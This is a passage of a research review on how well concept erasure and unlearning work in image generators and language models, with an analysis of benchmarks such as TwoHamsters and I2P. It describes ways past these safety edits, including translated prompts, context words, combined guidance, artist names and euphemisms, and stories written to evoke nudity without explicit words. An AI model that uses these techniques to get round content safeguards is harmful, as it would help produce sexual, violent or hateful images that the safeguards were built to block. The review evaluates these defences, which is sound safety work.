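Mickey Mouse is "Topolino" in Italian, and the original model draws him in only 34.2% of images from the Italian prompts, compared with 63% to 78% in the other four languages. ESD lowers the Italian rate to 1.1% and UCE lowers it to 0.3%, but this doesn't prove that they erase "Topolino". The translations may have used both names, and the original model may have drawn the character only when the prompt said "Mickey". In that case, the model had no link between "Topolino" and the character for either method to erase.

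The benchmark's scoring of styles and characters adds a smaller bias. Its vision-language model first checks three images that the original model generated from the same prompt. If none of them shows the target, the edited model's image doesn't count as a leak, even if it clearly shows the target. This rule must affect translated prompts more often than English ones.

The unsafe prompts are the most fully translated, because their meaning is carried by ordinary words, which change between languages. The edits also work worst on this category in English. Six of the seven methods retain over half of the unsafe images, and UCE retains 93%, so a user who wanted such images would gain little by switching to French.

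All five languages use the Latin alphabet and are close relatives of English or have lent it much of its vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably produce few recognisable targets from Hindi or Chinese prompts, even before an edit. This limit doesn't apply to newer generators that take their text encoder from a multilingual language model. If the encoder represents "dog" and its Hindi equivalent equally well but in different places, the base rate is high in both languages, and an edit trained in English could leave more of the concept recoverable through Hindi.

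### Language models often keep facts in other languages

Researchers have studied this problem more systematically in language models, where removing knowledge is called "unlearning". In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught the multilingual model Aya-Expanse facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then trained it to forget two of the authors in one language at a time. The forgetting was mostly limited to that language. After unlearning in English, for example, the model answered an English question about one author's prize incorrectly but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

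Unlearning in one language partly carried over to others. Unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the forgotten answers in English to 20% of its earlier value, while unlearning in English cut their probability in Russian only to 38%. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax, but the correlation was modest, at 0.35 to 0.40.

Unlearning had a different effect on stereotypes than on facts. When Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to stop choosing stereotyped answers about nationalities, it chose them less often in all ten languages. However, the questions were multiple-choice and the training rewarded the answer "Unknown", so the model may have learned to pick that option in any language without losing the stereotype. If it did lose the stereotype, the result is encouraging for concept erasure, since a stereotype is closer to a general concept than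 a fact about one author is.

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) covered 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models facts in one language, removed them in the same language with one of three methods, and then varied the languages of the question and answer. Their removal score is 0% when nothing is removed and 100% when the model responds like one that never learned the facts.

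With both question and answer in another language, average removal was 64% for the method RMU, 82% for SimNPO and 110% for GradDiff. A figure above 100% means that the model gave the right answers less probability than a model that had never seen them. But GradDiff reached 90% removal in only 71% of the other languages, and RMU in 18%. Forgetting therefore spreads further than Farashah and colleagues found, but how far varies by language and method.

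An image generator outputs a picture, which has no language, so translating its prompt is most like translating a question while the answer stays in the original language. In that condition, all three methods removed between 91% and 96% on average, nearly as much as without translation. This agrees with the small leaks in most of Moon and colleagues' comparisons.

Changing only the script of a question can bring back a removed fact. Skow and colleagues removed facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, with the answers in the usual Hindi script. In their example, the model's probability for the right answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Hindi script.

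## Combinations of ordinary words

A prompt can also recover an erased concept by combining words that the edit left alone. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Superman. A model that has lost the name might still draw him when prompted for a man, blue tights and a red cape.

Combinations cause a second problem that has little to do with recovery. Pictures of a child or a glass of wine are harmless, but a picture of a child drinking wine shows underage drinking. The unwanted meaning exists only in the combination, so no erased concept has returned. A better edit might remove Superman, but few developers would accept a model that can't draw children or wine.

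### Adding up the guidance from several prompts

Some generators accept several prompts for one picture, compute the guidance for each, and add the results. This works because guidance is roughly additive for some concepts. For example, the guidance for "sports car" is close to the sum of the guidance for "car" and the guidance for "fast". If edits are local, as Petsiuk and Saenko suppose, erasing "sports car" leaves most of the guidance for "car" and "fast" intact, and adding the two can restore the erased concept.

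Petsiuk and Saenko tested this by erasing 15 objects and characters, including zebras, golf balls and R2-D2, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concept ablation, ESD-u and UCE. They used ChatGPT to write 20 prompts for each target and generated five images per prompt with each model. They ran the edited models both in the usual way and with combined guidance.

They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the target's name, then counted the images that scored above a threshold taken from the original model's scores. If the threshold is the original model's median score, 50% of its images pass by definition, so an edited model with 10% of its images passing has a retained share of about a fifth.

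Combined guidance raised the pass rate at every threshold. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the increase for ESD-u and UCE as "manyfold", and in some cases several images passed where none had before. Concept ablation was the easiest method to circumvent at its default of 100 training steps, though doubling the steps made it more resistant. ESD-u and UCE were more resistant but did more damage to other concepts. After ESD-u erased R2-D2, for example, the model often also failed to draw C-3PO.

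The increase may be somewhat overstated, because the original model ran only with single prompts, and combined guidance might have raised its scores too.

The result is also not quite recovery by wording, because all 20 prompts contain the target's name and the concept comes back through the way the software combines several prompts. This requires either an interface that accepts several prompts, which Midjourney and Stability AI both offered when the paper came out in 2024, or a copy of the weights. The result does show that the edited models could still draw zebras.

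### Jockeys without horses

A single ordinary prompt can also recover an erased concept by naming things that usually appear with it. A jockey at a racetrack is nearly always on a horse, so a model that has learned from captions about jockeys may draw a horse even if the prompt doesn't mention one. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that used context words from real image captions but left out the target's name.

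The targets were dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, with about 200 images for each kind of prompt. CLIP labelled each image with one of 65 concepts. The original model drew the target in 58.7% of images from the context prompts, though this rate varied widely between targets. The table gives retained shares, calculated from the averages, for seven of the methods. The last column covers related concepts, such as donkey for horse. SEOT and SAFREE alter the prompt's embedding at generation time.

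| Method | Target, from its name | Target, from context words | Related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19% | 18% | 89% |
| SEOT | 17% | 42% | 85% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 15% | 72% |
| SAFREE | 9% | 14% | 65% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 1% | 59% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 5% | 56% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 6% | 18% |

For most of these methods, context words recover the erased concept more often than its name does, but less often than EMMA's descriptions do. UCE's average raw rate of 10.5% is misleading. The standard deviation is 23.4 points, which is possible for five rates with that average only if four of them are close to zero. UCE therefore blocked recovery through context words almost completely for four targets and hardly at all for the fifth.

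The methods that leak least also do more damage to related concepts. Wang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and offer a proof. They record the activity in one of the U-Net's cross-attention layers for each prompt and treat it as a point in space. The points from all prompts that produce a horse make up the region for "horse". The overlap κ is the share of that region (slightly enlarged) that other concepts' regions also cover. Their bound is

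$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here ε is the highest probability, across all prompts, that the model still produces the target, and γ is the average distance the edit moves the points of other concepts. L limits how fast the probability of drawing something can change as its point moves. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) must change other concepts somewhat.

The formula is less decisive than it looks because relating κ, a share of the target's own region, to γ, an average over other concepts' prompts, takes an extra assumption. For example, three quarters of the horse region might overlap with donkeys and ponies while almost none of the prompts for castles or teapots come near it.

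A bigger problem is that some of the chosen neighbours are kinds of the erased concept. The listed neighbours of "dog" are "puppy" and "labrador". For "horse", "mare" alone gives an estimated overlap of 0.78, "pony" raises it to 0.81, and five further neighbours add nothing, so much of the measured overlap is with words for kinds of horse. Estimated overlap runs from 0.27 for castle to 0.89 for dog, and STEREO's retained share for neighbours falls from 32% for castle to 2% for dog, as the theory predicts. However, much of the apparent damage to the neighbours of "dog" may be correct erasure. EMMA would count a surviving "kitten" as a leak from "cat", whereas Wang and colleagues count it as a success.

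However, some of the damage is real. STEREO also kept only 71% of the pictures of unrelated concepts. An edit can also damage harmless things that usually appear with the target. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found this with stars after Van Gogh was erased, and with fresh water after the tench, a freshwater fish, was erased.

### Pictures that are unsafe only as a whole

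The second problem now has a large benchmark, TwoHamsters, named after an animal that is peaceful alone and fights when housed with another. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built it from 51 pairs of concepts. Each concept in a pair has to be acceptable alone, and a picture of both has to suggest something harmful. The pairs fall into six categories:

| Category | Pairs |
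|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

A language model played people of different faiths, ages and occupations to propose pairs of concepts, and experts chose which pairs to use. Another model wrote about 100,000 prompts, which automatic filters and three human annotators cut to about 20,000. Of these, 5,851 are for an unsafe pair and 11,702 are for one concept alone. Most of the rest test safe pairs or the merging and editing of pictures.

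Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models: ten that take only text, and three that also accept images. A classifier trained on the benchmark checks each picture for both concepts and for an unsafe meaning. Three of the measures matter most here:

- The **unsafe alignment rate** (UAR) is the share of unsafe-pair prompts for which the picture shows both concepts.
- The **defence rate** (MDR) is the share for which the model avoids a picture that shows both concepts and is unsafe.
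- The **conditional defence rate** (CMDR) is the share of safe pictures among those that do show both concepts.

FLUX.1 drew both concepts in 99.35% of cases and avoided the unsafe result in only 1.57%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both in 48.6% and avoided the unsafe result in 58.5%. The older model scored better mostly because it often failed to draw both concepts, and a picture that leaves one out counts as a successful defence. Among pictures that showed both, only 14.7% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's were safe, compared with 0.9% of FLUX.1's.

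OpenAI's GPT-image-2 did little better when prompted with text, producing the unsafe pair in 84% of 510 cases. The rate was 67% when it had to merge two pictures and 30% when it had to add one concept to an existing picture. The 30% figure is low mainly because the model often failed to add the concept.

### Does following instructions better make a model less safe?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does, and call this an "instruction-safety dilemma". Across the ten text-only models, the defence rate does fall almost steadily as the alignment rate rises. But the measures are linked by definition:

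$$\text{MDR}=1-\text{UAR}\,(1-\text{CMDR})$$

A model that draws more of the requested pairs therefore has a lower defence rate, unless it also becomes better at making them harmless. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn both concepts as reliably as FLUX.1 while keeping its own conditional rate of 14.7%, its defence rate would have been 1 − 0.9935 × 0.8533, or about 15%. So roughly three quarters of the gap between the two models comes from FLUX.1 drawing both concepts more reliably.

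The remaining quarter is harder to interpret because the test prompts were selected using FLUX.1's pictures. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if FLUX.1's picture matched the requested concepts, and annotators then used the same pictures to check that the pair looked unsafe. Most prompts on which FLUX.1 failed or drew something innocent therefore dropped out. This selection partly accounts for FLUX.1's figures of 99.35% and 1.57%, and another model would probably have scored nearer those extremes if its pictures had been used instead.

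A weaker form of the basic claim holds. A generator can produce a harmful combination of two things only if it can put both in one picture, which newer generators can do. This ability makes them both more useful and more capable of harm. There is little sign that older models could recognise a harmful scene, and the results don't show that newer ones have lost such an ability. Zhang and colleagues found that FLUX.1's attention maps located each concept but contained nothing that corresponded to the harmful relation between them.

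### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Nie and colleagues designed a method called COGFD to erase combinations of ordinary words. In their harmless example, "child and flowers", the edited model should stop drawing a child with flowers but still draw a child with a ball, or a vase of flowers.

COGFD first uses GPT-4 to list other combinations with the same theme, along with the parts of each. One GPT-4 agent writes the list and a second checks it. Training then uses the loss

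$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

D is the difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a text, m is the combination and the c_i are its parts. The first term shrinks as the model's response to the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows if the response to any part changes. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which protects the parts strongly. In an invented example, if D is 3 for the combination and 0 for the parts, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.90. If the parts' differences add up to 0.2 instead, the loss rises to about 1.10, which is higher than before training.

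They compute D only over the early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the CLIP score for the erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the final steps instead lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0. When they removed the information about which parts belong to each combination, the score for the parts dropped to 25.0.

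Another test used 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a sketch of a cat. Nie and colleagues trained the model with each method until it drew neither the object nor the style when asked for the combination. They then asked for the same objects in other styles and for other objects in the same styles.

| Method | Object recognised in other styles | Style recognised with other objects |
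|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn, which retrains only the weights most involved in generating the target, kept the objects but lost the styles. Forget-Me-Not did roughly the reverse. Both seem to remove a combination by removing one of its parts, a problem COGFD largely avoids.

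Nie and colleagues also tested other wordings of ten harmful themes, most of them involving minors. For each theme, they trained on one combination and tested on 99 others, and people judged the images. COGFD produced the fewest inappropriate images in every theme. However, COGFD used GPT-4's list of related combinations, while the other methods started from a single combination, so the list may explain much of the advantage. Giving UCE or ESD the same list would have been a fairer test of COGFD's loss.

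### Nine methods against ten pairs

COGFD did much worse in TwoHamsters. Zhang and colleagues applied nine methods to SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, for the ten pairs with the most prompts. Two of these methods only add a negative prompt or a system prompt at generation time. KSCU, SPEED and Prompt Slider are newer editing methods, and KSCU is largely the work of the same research group.

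The second column of the table is 100 minus the defence rate, and the retained shares are calculated from it.

| Method | Unsafe pair drawn | Retained share | One concept alone | Safe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 77.3% | – | 95.9% | 89.8% |
| KSCU | 55.4% | 72% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| ESD | 60.1% | 78% | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| UCE | 61.4% | 79% | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| SPEED | 62.4% | 81% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
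| COGFD | 62.4% | 81% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Negative prompt | 65.9% | 85% | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| RECE | 67.6% | 88% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| System prompt | 73.4% | 95% | 96.5% | 91.6% |
| Prompt Slider | 75.6% | 98% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

Every method removed less than a third of the unsafe pictures. COGFD kept the individual concepts almost intact, as intended, but left 81% of the unsafe pairs. Zhang and colleagues ran every method with default settings, and most of the methods were developed for older versions of Stable Diffusion, so tuning might help. A CLIP score and a rate of unsafe pictures also measure different things. Even so, COGFD's good results on version 1.5 evidently don't carry over to SDXL without further work.

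Zhang and colleagues describe the cost to harmless concepts as severe. Their results for single concepts and safe pairs don't support that, except perhaps for RECE. (They also say KSCU lost the most, but RECE did worse both on single concepts and on unrelated pairs.)

The evidence for severe damage comes from the benchmark's other 50 or so pairs, the unrelated ones, for which the share of pictures showing both concepts fell from 88.5% to between 67.0% and 78.2%. That 88.5% is hard to reconcile with SDXL's 76.8% over all the pairs, since leaving out one pair shouldn't raise the average by 12 points. If the true starting point was about 77%, some of these methods did hardly any damage. On this evidence, erasure's main fault was suppressing too little.

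A longer list of pairs wouldn't solve the problem either. The 79 everyday objects in EMMA form 3,081 pairs, not counting combinations with people, places or a third object, and new associations keep appearing.

Filters, the usual alternative, struggle with these pictures for a similar reason. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter caught none of the unsafe images in TwoHamsters. The best single filter, which reads the prompt, caught 83%, but its accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the harmless cases. Training two image filters on half of the pairs raised their detection rates on the other half from 21% and 25% to between 68% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this is well below the rates for familiar pairs, but it is still a large improvement.

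### Who decides that a picture is unsafe

People often disagree about whether a combination is harmful, but rarely about whether a picture shows a horse. TwoHamsters counts a city in a sandstorm as societal harm and playing cards with gambling chips as a restricted activity, although many newspapers would print the first and card games for money are legal in many countries. The three annotators, all among the paper's authors, agreed fairly well (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but as colleagues they are likely to share much of their background.

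Judges who share a background can miss harms that depend on local meaning. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,709 prompts from six regions for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are harmful in one culture, for example because of an insulting gesture or a religious offence. When automated judges took on the persona of someone from a region, they mainly recognised that region's harms and missed the others. This casts some doubt on how TwoHamsters found its pairs, because a language model playing many personas may know some cultures' taboos much better than others'.

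People also differ on whether a stereotype is harmful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups from several countries judged generated pictures of their own cultures. The Swiss group reported stereotypes in all of the pictures but flagged none as demeaning. A rule that treats every stereotype as harm would have rejected all of these pictures, even though the group's own judgement would have passed them.

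The disagreement doesn't affect TwoHamsters' alignment rate, which depends only on whether both concepts are in the picture, so the finding that newer models draw more of the requested pairs still holds. It does affect the defence rates, because they also depend on what the classifier labels as unsafe. The classifier's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.83 on the benchmark's own pairs, but at only 0.49 on combinations from Nie and colleagues' collection that were not in its training data.

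## Unsafe prompts that users wrote

Researchers or language models wrote most of the prompts in the tests described so far. Prompts collected from real users show how people request unsafe images without naming the unsafe content, and how people who wanted something else get such images by accident. An edit trained on the name of a category has to prevent unsafe images in both cases.

### Where I2P's prompts came from

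I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", is the standard collection of unsafe prompts that users wrote. Schramowski and colleagues built it from Lexica, a search engine for pictures made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts behind them. They searched for 26 keywords and phrases in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts of the top 250 pictures for each search and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts.

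Lexica ranks its results by how closely the picture matches the search in CLIP's embedding space. A prompt could therefore enter I2P without containing any word for the unsafe content, as long as its picture matched the keyword. Schramowski and colleagues ran the prompts through Perspective, a tool that rates the toxicity of online comments, and it rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Toxicity was only weakly related to how often a prompt produced inappropriate images, so a filter for offensive words would miss most unsafe prompts. But more than 1.5% of the prompts probably name the unsafe content, because a plain request for a nude or a battle isn't toxic the way an insult is.

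Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from these prompts 39% of the time. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Schramowski and colleagues combined two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, and estimate that the pair wrongly flags about 9% of images, which would put the true rate closer to a third.

### DiffusionDB and the server behind both collections

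DiffusionDB is far larger than I2P. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) built it from the chat logs of Stable Diffusion's official Discord server, where users typed prompts to a bot that replied with pictures. It contains 14 million images matched to 1.8 million different prompts. Lexica's prompts came from the same server, so I2P and DiffusionDB are not independent samples of what people type.

The server banned sexual, violent and hateful images, and the generator blurred any picture that its built-in filter caught. Some unsafe pictures still got through. The ban may partly explain why so few of I2P's prompts look offensive, since anyone who wanted an unsafe picture had a reason not to ask for it openly. The logs don't show whether a user who got an unsafe picture had disguised the request or hadn't wanted one.

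The users weren't typical either. They had access before the model's public release, and Wang and colleagues suspect that most were enthusiasts who had already used other generators. The users wrote 98.3% of their prompts in English.

### Kinds of indirect signal

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, compared prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images, drawn from several sources. Prompts from the forum 4chan mostly used explicit sexual words, while most of those from Lexica, I2P and DiffusionDB relied on references to art.

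An artistic reference names an artist or genre whose work often contains nudity or gore. The model learned this link from training captions, just as it learned to link jockeys with horses. A euphemism suggests the content without stating it, sometimes through a word that also has an innocent meaning. Other prompts describe a body in unusual detail or a scene in which nudity or injury would be expected.

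Prompts that refer to art can easily produce images their users didn't expect. Some users in Wu and colleagues' sample asked for clothed figures, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still produced nudity, which these users presumably didn't want. The models had linked the artist in the prompt more strongly with nudity than with a painting style. SDXL produced safe images in a plausible style for all 29 art-related and suggestive prompts that Wu and colleagues examined closely. However, they had picked prompts on which SDXL did better than version 1.5, so this doesn't show that SDXL solved the problem.

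Schramowski and colleagues found that a user can get nudity without mentioning art or anything sexual. They changed only the nationality in a neutral prompt. Across 50 countries, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit nudity in 35% of images on average, and in more than 75% for Japan. The training data had the same bias. Among the 100 training images closest to the Japanese version of the prompt, about 90% showed nudity, compared with an average of 22% for all the countries.

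For *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from Lexica for violent, pornographic, disturbing and hateful images, discarded any that contained a word from a list of unsafe terms, and kept more than 2,000. None of the six generators they tested had undergone concept erasure. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe images 33% of the time, SDXL 31%, Midjourney 27%, DALL-E 3 18% and DALL-E 2 13%. Yang and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it, which catches more unsafe images but also adds false alarms.

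### Seven erasure methods on I2P

Moon and colleagues used I2P to test the seven methods from their translation test, and compared the results with those for their benchmark's machine-written English prompts. The retained shares are calculated from their rates.

| Method | Unsafe images, I2P | Retained share | Unsafe images, benchmark's own prompts | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% | – | 64.7% | – |
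| SLD | 16.0% | 47% | 33.9% | 52% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 51% | 27.2% | 42% |
| ESD | 18.9% | 56% | 34.3% | 53% |
| CA | 25.4% | 75% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Selective Amnesia | 25.7% | 76% | 32.7% | 51% |
| MACE | 27.4% | 81% | 34.4% | 53% |
| UCE | 35.6% | 105% | 60.3% | 93% |

UCE had almost no effect on either set. Its increase of almost two points on I2P could be due to chance if each prompt produced one image.

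Six of the seven methods retain a larger share of the original model's unsafe images on I2P than on the benchmark's own prompts, even though all seven have lower raw unsafe rates on I2P. MACE, for example, leaves 27.4% of images unsafe on I2P and 34.4% on the benchmark's prompts, but the original model's rate on I2P was only 33.9%.

Part of that reversal comes from false alarms, which make up a larger share of the flagged images when few images are unsafe. Subtracting nine points from every rate to correct for them, in line with Schramowski and colleagues' estimate, puts Receler's retained share at 33% on both sets and ESD's at 40% on I2P and 45% on the benchmark's prompts. The difference between the sets remains large for MACE (74% on I2P against 46%) and Selective Amnesia (67% against 43%). So the users' prompts get past these two edits more easily than the benchmark's do, but ESD and Receler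 show no clear difference.

I2P also covers hate, harassment and illegal activity, which Moon and colleagues didn't try to erase. Their edits targeted nudity, violence and disturbing images. A picture of a theft doesn't show that an edit to remove nudity failed.

### How a low base rate can pass for success

Moon and colleagues doubt that I2P is a good test of nudity. According to the figures supplied with the dataset, NudeNet gives a probability of nudity above 50% for only 2.8% of the images. If an edit reduced that to 1%, the developer could truthfully report that 99% of images were safe, even though more than a third of the nudity remained.

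Scores that count safe images hide this problem. In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) report a "nudity removal rate", but it measures the share of images without detected nudity, whether or not an edit removed any. On I2P, SDXL scores 94.6% before erasure and 99.0% after ForceForget. The edit reduced the share of images with detected nudity by about four fifths, but the unedited model's 94.6% would look like a good result to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

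Other researchers report much higher base rates for what they also call I2P. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, found nudity in 36.4% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P. Their percentages fit a total of 931 images, the number of prompts in the sexual category, rather than the full set of 4,703. They also set NudeNet's threshold at 0.45, so it flagged images more readily.

In their test, UCE reduced the rate from 36.4% to 6.2%, a retained share of 17%. In Moon and colleagues' test, the retained share was 105%. The two tests used different detectors, and their UCE settings may also have differed. Moon and colleagues used Q16, which responds to many things besides nudity.

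Han and Li's results for RECE, a method related to UCE, show how much this choice can matter. In images from the full I2P set, NudeNet found 435 exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks before the edit and 23 after it, a retained share of 5%. A version of Q16 flagged 35.6% of images from the sexual category before the edit and 25.2% after it, a retained share of 71%. RECE evidently removed most of the nudity but left many images that Q16 still flagged as inappropriate.

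Even the nudity counts need to be interpreted carefully. Han and Li's published total for the original model is 810 body parts, of which 375 are feet, bellies and armpits. An edit could lower that total a good deal without reducing nudity, for example by making the model draw more people in shoes.

### Han and Li's "explicit" and "implicit" prompts

Han and Li also compared explicit with implicit sexual prompts, but their labels don't match the definitions used so far. The explicit set contains 200 user prompts from DiffusionDB. The implicit set contains artists' names and short suggestive phrases that Wu and colleagues picked out of collected prompts, with ten images for each.

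For the explicit set, Han and Li oddly chose prompts with a low score for unsafe text (0.3 or less) and a high score for unsafe images (0.97 to 1). The wording of these prompts looked harmless, so many may be closer to implicit prompts. Some probably contain explicit words, because the text detector misses about a third of unsafe prompts by Wang and colleagues' estimate.

The image scores are unreliable too. Wang and colleagues checked images with scores above 0.5 by hand and found that only 32% were unsafe. Images that Stable Diffusion's own filter had blurred have a special score of 2, so Han and Li's range excluded them, though they may have been among the worst. This could explain why the original model produced nudity from only 22% of the selected prompts.

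The next table gives the share of images with nudity, followed by the retained share in brackets.

| Method | User prompts from DiffusionDB ("explicit") | Names and short phrases ("implicit") |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 33.9% |
| ESD | 10.5% (48%) | 7.9% (23%) |
| Selective Amnesia | 7.5% (34%) | 12.1% (36%) |
| RECE | 4.0% (18%) | 2.7% (8%) |
| SLD | 3.0% (14%) | 2.9% (9%) |
| SAFREE | 2.5% (11%) | 0% (0%) |
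| CA | 2.0% (9%) | 2.1% (6%) |
| MACE | 0.5% (2%) | 2.9% (9%) |
| ForceForget | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

ForceForget, Han and Li's own method, retrains the model with a reward for pictures that a classifier labels as safe. For most of the other methods, the users' prompts brought back at least as large a share of the nudity as the short phrases did. Many of the differences amount to only a few images, since one picture is 0.5% of 200, but ESD's is much larger, at 48% against 23%.

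This is weak evidence on whether naming the content matters, because neither set clearly contains the name. But it suggests that a short list of known suggestive phrases is a poor substitute for full prompts from users. A developer who tested ESD only on the list would have underestimated the leak by half.

### Stories without explicit words

Nguyen and Patel tested scene descriptions by asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for 100 stories, about 60 words each, that would lead a generator to draw nudity without using any explicit words. They ran the stories on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

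They compared SAFREE with EraseFlow, which retrains the generator, and with their own method, CGCE, which uses a classifier to find and correct unsafe embeddings. The table shows the results alongside those for I2P, with retained shares in brackets.

| Prompts and method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, original model | 31% | 57% | 78% |
| Stories, SAFREE | 10% (32%) | 18% (32%) | 67% (86%) |
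| Stories, EraseFlow | 0% (0%) | 13% (23%) | 15% (19%) |
| Stories, CGCE | 0% (0%) | 6% (11%) | 8% (10%) |
| I2P, original model | 36.4% | 31.9% | 38.6% |
| I2P, SAFREE | 12.4% (34%) | 16.4% (51%) | 37.8% (98%) |
| I2P, EraseFlow | 4.9% (14%) | 12.4% (39%) | 10.5% (27%) |
| I2P, CGCE | 4.6% (13%) | 10.0% (31%) | 8.1% (21%) |

On FLUX, SAFREE's reduction from 78% to 67% could be due to chance because there were only 100 stories, but the gap between SAFREE and the other two methods is much too large to be explained by chance.

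EraseFlow and CGCE both left a larger share of the nudity from the users' prompts than from the stories on all three generators, although the stories look like the harder test. CGCE had an advantage with the stories because Gemini wrote them, and Gemini and another language model had also written the pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that Nguyen and Patel used to train CGCE's classifier. Users in 2022 often strung together artists' names and technical terms, and a classifier trained on Gemini's prose may have learned less about such prompts.

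### Do better text encoders widen the leak?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts only with CLIP, and a 60-word story can come close to CLIP's limit of 77 tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use T5, an encoder that was trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text and handles long sentences better.

Before any erasure, the newer generators produced nudity from the stories at rates of 57% and 78%, up from 31%. There was no such increase on I2P, whose prompts average only 20 tokens, which CLIP can already handle. This pattern would be expected if a better encoder mainly helps with long prompts whose meaning is spread over several sentences, but the newer generators also have different image networks and training data.

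Even before erasure, a newer model can produce fewer unsafe images than an older one because of its training data. Wu and colleagues ran 1,334 collected prompts on three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the average share of unsafe images fell from 20.9% for version 1.5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for SDXL. The makers of version 2.1 had filtered sexual images out of its training data, and Wu and colleagues suspect that SDXL's makers did the same. The drop was mostly in sexual content. Two of the researchers judged the other four categories by eye and saw similar levels in all three versions.

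EraseFlow and CGCE appear to miss a larger share of the content on newer models, though the share is still limited. On I2P, the share they left was at least 1.5 times as high on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the stories, both methods removed everything on version 1.4 but left between 10% and 23% on the newer models.

SAFREE did much worse, which Nguyen and Patel attribute to T5. SAFREE looks for tokens whose vectors lie close to the unsafe concept and removes that concept from them. In T5, each token's vector takes in so much of the surrounding sentence that a harmless word such as "woman" can carry the meaning of an explicit word beside it. Even when Nguyen and Patel made SAFREE change every token, it removed only part of the nudity in their example.

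The encoder is only part of the explanation, because SAFREE also uses a negative prompt, a text that guidance steers the picture away from, and FLUX doesn't support these. When Nguyen and Patel switched off the negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE's retained share on I2P rose from 51% to 94%, nearly as high as on FLUX. Most of the difference between the two newer generators therefore comes from the negative prompt. The same test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would show how much SAFREE's changes to the embedding achieve with CLIP alone.

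A better encoder doesn't necessarily defeat erasure. With the same encoders that SAFREE faced, EraseFlow and CGCE removed over three quarters of the nudity from the stories on both newer generators. But a weak edit leaves more unsafe images when the model's base rate is higher. If an edit leaves a third of the unsafe images, they make up 10% of all images for a model with a base rate of 31%, and 26% for a model with a base rate of 78%.

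### How close these prompts come to ordinary use

None of these tests measures how often an ordinary person would get an unsafe picture. Schramowski and colleagues searched for prompts whose pictures resembled unsafe keywords, so the 39% applies to prompts already suspected of producing unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues searched in a similar way, and Han and Li picked DiffusionDB prompts with high image scores.

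A random sample of prompts from DiffusionDB, run through both the original model and an edited one, would give a better estimate. It would show how often users of the server where the prompts were collected would have seen unsafe images, and how many of those images the edit would have prevented. The results would still apply only to English-speaking enthusiasts in 2022, on a server that banned such content.

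Users wrote all the collected prompts for models without these edits, a limitation that better sampling can't fix. The logs therefore don't show how users would reword a prompt that stopped working after an erasure. This makes the prompts better evidence about people who come across unsafe images by accident than about people determined to get them.

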